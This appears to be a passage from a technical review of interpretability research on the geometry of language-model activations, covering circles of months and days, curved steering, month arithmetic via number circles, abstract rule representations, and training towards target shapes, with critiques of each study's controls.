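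Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from one layer of a language model to the next. Word co-occurrence predicts the circle, but it doesn't predict how the layers use the prompt to determine which meaning of "May" applies.

These studies also do not establish that co-occurrence causes the circle of months in a language model. Karkada and colleagues deleted entries from a table and recomputed word embeddings, but did not retrain a language model on altered text. A stronger test would be to train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on text with the seasonal associations of many words scrambled. If co-occurrence is the cause, the circle should weaken or disappear in the second model.

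## Experiments that change the geometry

A model could arrange the months in a circle because of word statistics and still answer questions about months in some other way. To find out whether a model uses an arrangement, researchers have to change that arrangement and observe the output. They have mostly done this with days, months and numbers, where they know in advance what shape to expect.

### Circles, lines and clusters of dates

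In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers at the time assumed that models represent every concept along a single line. A circle needs two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues had to rule out that it was two separate one-dimensional features. They checked whether any rotation makes the two coordinates statistically independent, or splits the points into groups that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. No rotation makes a circle's coordinates independent, because each constrains the other. For example, if a day's horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, its vertical coordinate must be zero.

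They then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions that require adding to a day or month. They concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Later work has cast doubt on this claim for a closely related model.

A plot that looks like a circle might fit another shape equally well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare candidate shapes. Each shape specifies how far apart any two items should be. On a circle of radius 1, two dates separated by a fraction δ of a year should be at a distance of

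2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

Dates half a year apart are then at distance 2, and 31 December almost touches 1 January. For clusters, the distance is 0 between items in the same group and 1 between items in different groups. The method finds the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces the required distances. It then calculates the remaining mismatch, called stress, on examples it has not seen:

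stress = Σ (distance in the projection − required distance)² / Σ (required distance)²

The prompts described three people and a date for each, then asked a question. The dates formed a circle at the last token when the question was who did something first, but the same kind of sentence produced separate clusters when the question was who was born in a particular season. The best-fitting shape was mostly the same across three model families, but several shapes often had nearly equal stress, and Tiblias and colleagues needed hundreds of resampled datasets to choose the best one. No shape fitted well when they randomised the labels.

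One experiment tested whether the models used these arrangements by adding random noise to the activation of the date at the first layer. Noise in the subspace that the method had found reduced accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace contains date information the model needs. It is weaker evidence that the circular shape matters, because noise would reduce accuracy just as much if the dates lay there in a jumbled order. Testing the shape itself would require rearranging the dates while keeping them equally easy to tell apart.

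Answers tended to be more accurate when the shapes fit better (rank correlation 0.51), but only in the three Llama models that performed above chance.

### Moving along a curve

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The usual method adds a vector, such as the average activation for Thursday minus the average for Monday. Adding more of the vector moves the activation further along a straight line. If the days form a ring, this line cuts across it. In a ring of seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where there are no days. Halfway along the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday, the activation would be between Tuesday and Wednesday.

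In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and others about months, letters and ages. The researchers took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through the average activation for each correct answer. To steer from one answer to another, they moved along this curve in 50 steps, replacing the model's activation with the point at each step.

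They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Taking square roots of the probabilities makes the ordinary distance between two lists proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This curve was also a ring, because a model that answers "Friday" tends to give most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

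Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve better than straight-line distances did. Steering along the activation curve also kept the outputs closer to the output curve:

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, steering along the curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
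| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The last two columns give the distance −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) between the steered output p and the nearest point q on the output curve, added up over the whole path. This total was 2.6 to 3 times smaller when steering followed the activation curve than when it followed a straight line. Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas straight-line steering made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

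Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting with a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the activation curve fairly well for weekdays, months and letters, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. The match was poorer for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

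The same approach worked when the prompt itself defined the concept. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and had the model predict the next word in a long random walk over the grid. Distances along the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with output distances, and moving along one axis of the surface changed the word's row or column but not both. Co-occurrence in the training text can't directly explain this arrangement, because the words are neighbours only in the prompt.

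*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect for a model's predictions about normally distributed numbers. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the predictions much too spread out around 500. Steering along the curve moved the mean and roughly preserved the spread.

These experiments show that the choice of path matters, but "natural" has a narrow meaning here. Both curves interpolate between averages, so a steered output halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday scores well if it resembles a fitted blend of the two, even if the model never produces that blend without steering. Gupta and colleagues found few activations between neighbouring days, although they looked at the day's name in web text rather than at the position where a model is about to answer.

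Some agreement between activations and outputs is also unsurprising so late in the model. Few layers remain after layer 28, and the output layer scores words by weighted sums, so similar activations at this depth should usually give similar outputs. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, calls the match striking because the two geometries "need not align at all". The poor results for straight lines are more informative than this match.

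### A circle outside the calculation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than rotating around the circle of months. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It has computed the answer by layer 28.

They located the addition by searching for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for six months after October and another for two months after April. Copying only the input month from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from June to December. At the last token, such swaps worked over 95% of the time just before the small network in layer 18. Just after that network, the success rate for the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appeared. They could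 not reliably find the circle of answers at this token until layers 22 to 25. A circle for the input month existed throughout at the earlier token that names the month.

Feucht and colleagues then copied activations between months questions and plain sums. Copying from "6+8=" into a months question made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers even though both correspond to September. A model that worked only on a twelve-month circle would have produced the same output for both.

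The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. A circle with a period of 2 separates odd from even. Llama 3.1 8B combines several such circles. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. They could steer the model's answers about months by changing positions on circles fitted only to ordinary addition, although they had to make the circles ten times larger.

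These findings contradict a simple reading of Engels and colleagues for this model but are compatible with the steering results. The circle of months represents the answer once the model has computed it, so changing the circle at layer 28 changes the output without affecting the calculation. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and they leave intermediate steps to future work.

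### A hidden rule that reverses

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies categories that, unlike months and numbers, have no names or known order. The task uses four invented words, such as "baf" and "zir". On each trial, a participant sees one of the words and chooses left or right. The correct choice earns $25 or $5, and the wrong one earns nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct choice for every word reverses without warning. The categories are the two hidden rules that determine which choices are correct, and no word in the input names either rule.

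A participant who has learned four separate associations will have to relearn each one after a reversal, but one who understands that there are two rules can switch all four after a single unexpected outcome. The first appearance of another word after the reversal therefore distinguishes these two kinds of participant. If the participant gets it right, they have inferred the answer from what happened with the earlier word.

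Zeng and Wang tested people online and kept 41 of 58 sessions, excluding those with less than 80% overall accuracy. They also tested 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each, and several proprietary models. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trials that test for it was significantly above chance. Only 16.2% of the open-weight sessions met this standard, a much smaller share than among people. The share increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.83 between it and the logarithm of size.

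In sessions that showed inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero at the reversal and then jumped to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. Zeng and Wang see this as evidence that people and models adapt in a similar way. But they had selected these sessions for high accuracy on the trial where the jump occurs, which guaranteed some jump. People and models also received slightly different feedback. According to the paper's methods, people saw the result of their own choice, while a model's prompt always listed the correct response to each past trial, even when the model had chosen the other one.

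### Measuring whether a rule is abstract

The activations for four words under two rules form eight clouds. A classifier might separate the two rules by learning something specific to each word. The rule would then be decodable but not abstract. Zeng and Wang used two measures from neuroscience to test whether the rule was abstract or only decodable.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is a linear classifier's accuracy on combinations it was not trained on. The classifier trains on three of the four clouds for each rule and is tested on the remaining two, one from each rule. The score is the average over all 16 ways to choose the two test clouds, and chance is 0.5.

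The parallelism score measures whether changing the rule moves every word in the same direction. Four arrows each run from the average activation of a cloud under one rule to that of a cloud under the other. The score is the average cosine between these arrows, using the pairing of clouds that gives the highest value. Parallel arrows score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

An example with two words shows how the measures are related. Suppose that switching the rule moves "baf" from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and "zir" from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0). The two shifts are parallel, and a classifier trained only on "baf" also works for "zir". If "zir" instead moves to (3, 0, 1), the shifts are at right angles. A classifier trained on both words can still separate the rules, but one trained only on "baf" assigns both positions of "zir" to the same rule and is right half the time.

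Zeng and Wang recorded activations just before the model's choice, leaving out the first and last layers. The identity of the invented word was almost perfectly decodable at every depth. The hidden rule became clearer with depth, and its geometry was most regular in the top third of the layers. The scores there were higher in sessions that showed inference, in an analysis that tested generalisation across pairs of words:

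| Measure for the hidden rule, top third of layers | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| CCGP | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Parallelism score | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Such geometry evidently isn't enough for inference. Before the model saw the next word, CCGP for the rule was already 0.88 in sessions without inference and 0.91 in sessions with it. When the word arrived, CCGP fell to 0.58 and 0.67, respectively. Both kinds of session therefore represented the rule well between trials, but they differed more in how much of that representation remained when the model had to combine the rule with a word.

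Model size could also explain part of the difference. Larger models showed inference more often, and the rule was easier to decode from their activations. Zeng and Wang tested significance by shuffling the inference labels across all sessions, which doesn't separate differences between models from differences between sessions of the same model. Comparing successful and unsuccessful sessions within each model would be more convincing.

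### Training the geometry of the rule

Two training experiments go beyond this correlation. Both used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be trained while the original model stays frozen. In the first, the models learned to predict the correct responses and rewards in new sessions with different invented words. In the second, which Zeng and Wang call GeoStruct, the training only made the arrows between clouds more parallel for the rule, the response and the reward, without teaching the models what to output.

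| | Original models | After task training | After GeoStruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first revealing trial | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Task training raised the parallelism score for the rule from 0.481 to 0.638 (about 33%) and cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) from 0.591 to 0.666 (about 13%). The training did not explicitly reward parallelism, which suggests that it is a natural result of learning the task, but some other change could have caused both the geometry and the behaviour.

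GeoStruct tests the opposite direction, and the share of sessions with inference rose 2.7-fold. That figure overstates the improvement because a session counts only if it passes a strict threshold. With 12 reversals, for example, it needs at least 10 correct answers. A moderate gain in accuracy can therefore push many sessions over the threshold.

The effect of GeoStruct depended on which layers its loss applied to. Accuracy on the first revealing trial rose by 0.21 when the loss applied to the top third of layers, 0.17 for the middle third, 0.18 for all layers, and 0.05 for the lower third, which was not significant. The paper's introduction attributes the 2.7-fold rise to the higher layers, but the accuracy gain it reports with that rise is closer to the all-layer result. The comparison is evidence against the idea that any training with this loss would help. However, a loss on the lower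 layers can change only the weights below it, so the lower-third version could also change less of the model.

The main problem is that GeoStruct uses the correct answers during training. Calculating the arrows requires labels for the rule in force, the correct response and the reward it earns. Making the arrows for the response parallel therefore encourages the model to represent the correct response just before it answers. Zeng and Wang accurately describe this as training without a language-modelling objective, but it still uses task labels. The models may have improved because they learned from the labels which variables matter, rather than because the arrows became parallel.

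Further controls could separate these explanations. One would apply the same loss with shuffled labels. Another would use the true labels to make the rule easier to decode without making its arrows parallel. Zeng and Wang report neither of these controls. The ones they do report, such as matching the lengths of the activations and removing coordinates that respond strongly to one variable, concern the earlier comparison between sessions.

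The two training experiments also give a reason to doubt that parallelism is the main cause. GeoStruct on the top layers raised their parallelism score to about 0.87, while task training reached only 0.638 across all layers. Yet task training produced far more sessions with inference. The comparison is rough because the scores cover different layers, but models with more parallel arrows were not better at the task. The safest conclusion is that training on the rule's representation can improve inference, but how much its particular shape contributes is still unknown.

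### Training towards a target shape

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with stronger controls in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using the number circles that Feucht and colleagues had found in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 1,074 questions about months, with offsets of up to 95 months. It was always right when the input month and offset added up to 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was 36.3%.

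Todd and colleagues projected the activations at layer 18 onto eight planes, one for each combination of a variable (the input month or the offset) and a period (2, 5, 10 or 20). They then trained an adapter in an earlier layer to move the average activation for each value towards its ideal position on a circle. A second loss term controlled how far individual activations spread around their average. No part of the loss depended on the model's answers.

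This raised accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the answers. Both methods trained the model only on questions with sums up to 24. Ordinary training did better on sums from 25 to 48 (78.0% against 66.9%), while geometric training did better on sums from 49 to 96 (67.9% against 58.6%). These figures come from the best settings for each method. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%, which suggests that they perform equally well on this task.

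The controls address the question that GeoStruct left open:

| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Circles in the right planes, with values assigned to the wrong positions | 10.2% |
| The correct number, read by a linear probe | 45.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The model's own averages, moved further apart | 61.9% |
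| Ideal circles | 73.3% |

Teaching the model the two variables accounts for a good part of the improvement, since training towards a line gives 60.5%. Training towards ideal circles adds more than ten percentage points, so the shape of the target matters too. Training towards circles in random planes fails, which shows that the circle must also lie in the right plane.

Todd and colleagues got their best results by letting each value's cloud of activations spread 1.25 times as widely as in the original model while moving the clouds' centres 1.45 times as far from the middle, so the clouds became only slightly tighter relative to the distance between centres. Making the clouds as tight as possible did not help. A version that pulled every activation to its target, with no term to preserve the spread, reached only 45.0%.

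The cleaner circles are also not enough by themselves to raise accuracy much. When Todd and colleagues copied only the trained model's positions in the eight planes into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying its positions along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 68.9%. Those directions mainly encoded the sum of the input month and offset, which the geometric training did not target. Pushing the month and offset towards ideal circles seems to have improved the model's representation of their sum elsewhere in the activation.

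This complicates any claim that geometry causes behaviour. Behaviour improved after training on a geometric target, but most of the improvement passed through parts of the activation outside that target. GeoStruct could have worked in the same way, but we can't tell because Zeng and Wang did not copy the trained geometry back into the original models.

On another task, the more ideal shape went with worse performance. The model had to break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters since the last break. The count follows a helix in the activations of layer 5:

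| Model | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary training | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Geometric training | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Geometric training nearly halved the error, but ordinary training reduced it much further while barely improving the helix. The difference in error between the two was largest when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines, and shrank to about 0.4 characters after five or more. A good representation of the count helps, but the model also has to infer the line width and determine whether the next word will fit.

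### From circles to clouds of categories

Almost all these interventions concern concepts whose values have a known order, such as dates, ages and character counts. Researchers can write down the ideal shape of a year or a number line, but nobody knows the ideal arrangement of joy, fear and anger. Wurgaft and colleagues say their method has yet to be tested on refusal, sycophancy and persuasion. Distances between outputs are harder to measure for sycophancy, which can affect a whole answer in many ways, than for days of the week, where each output is a single day.

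In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered behavioural attributes of language models, which are closer to abstract categories than calendars or numbers are. They compared the shortest path through the activations with the straight-line distance and found that the ratio between the two, a measure of distortion, varied considerably between concepts. Curved steering worked better than straight steering, especially where the distortion was large. Curvature therefore seems to matter for these attributes too, but the experiments examined the path between activations rather than the shape of a category's cloud.

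Ordinary steering can't test the effect of that shape either. Adding the difference between the average fear and joy activations moves the joy cloud to where the fear cloud is, but leaves its radius and dimension unchanged. A change in the output would show that the cloud's position matters, but not whether a tighter or flatter cloud would have helped. The edits by Sakata and colleagues, which moved a place from one country to another, have the same limitation.

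The noise that Tiblias and colleagues added to dates widened their clouds of activations, and Todd and colleagues directly controlled the spread for each number. Nobody appears to have done the equivalent for emotions, topics or exam subjects, which most measurements of separability and clustering use. A simple experiment could use the emotion sentences of Kirsanov and colleagues and move each activation at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B a fixed fraction of the way towards the centre of its emotion. A control would do the same with randomly assigned emotions. Moving activations towards the correct emotion's centre would also reveal the answer, so a second control should move each cloud's centre by a similar amount without changing its width. If the model's answers improved only when each emotion's cloud was narrowed around its own centre, that would be direct evidence that the model uses the compactness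 of its categories.
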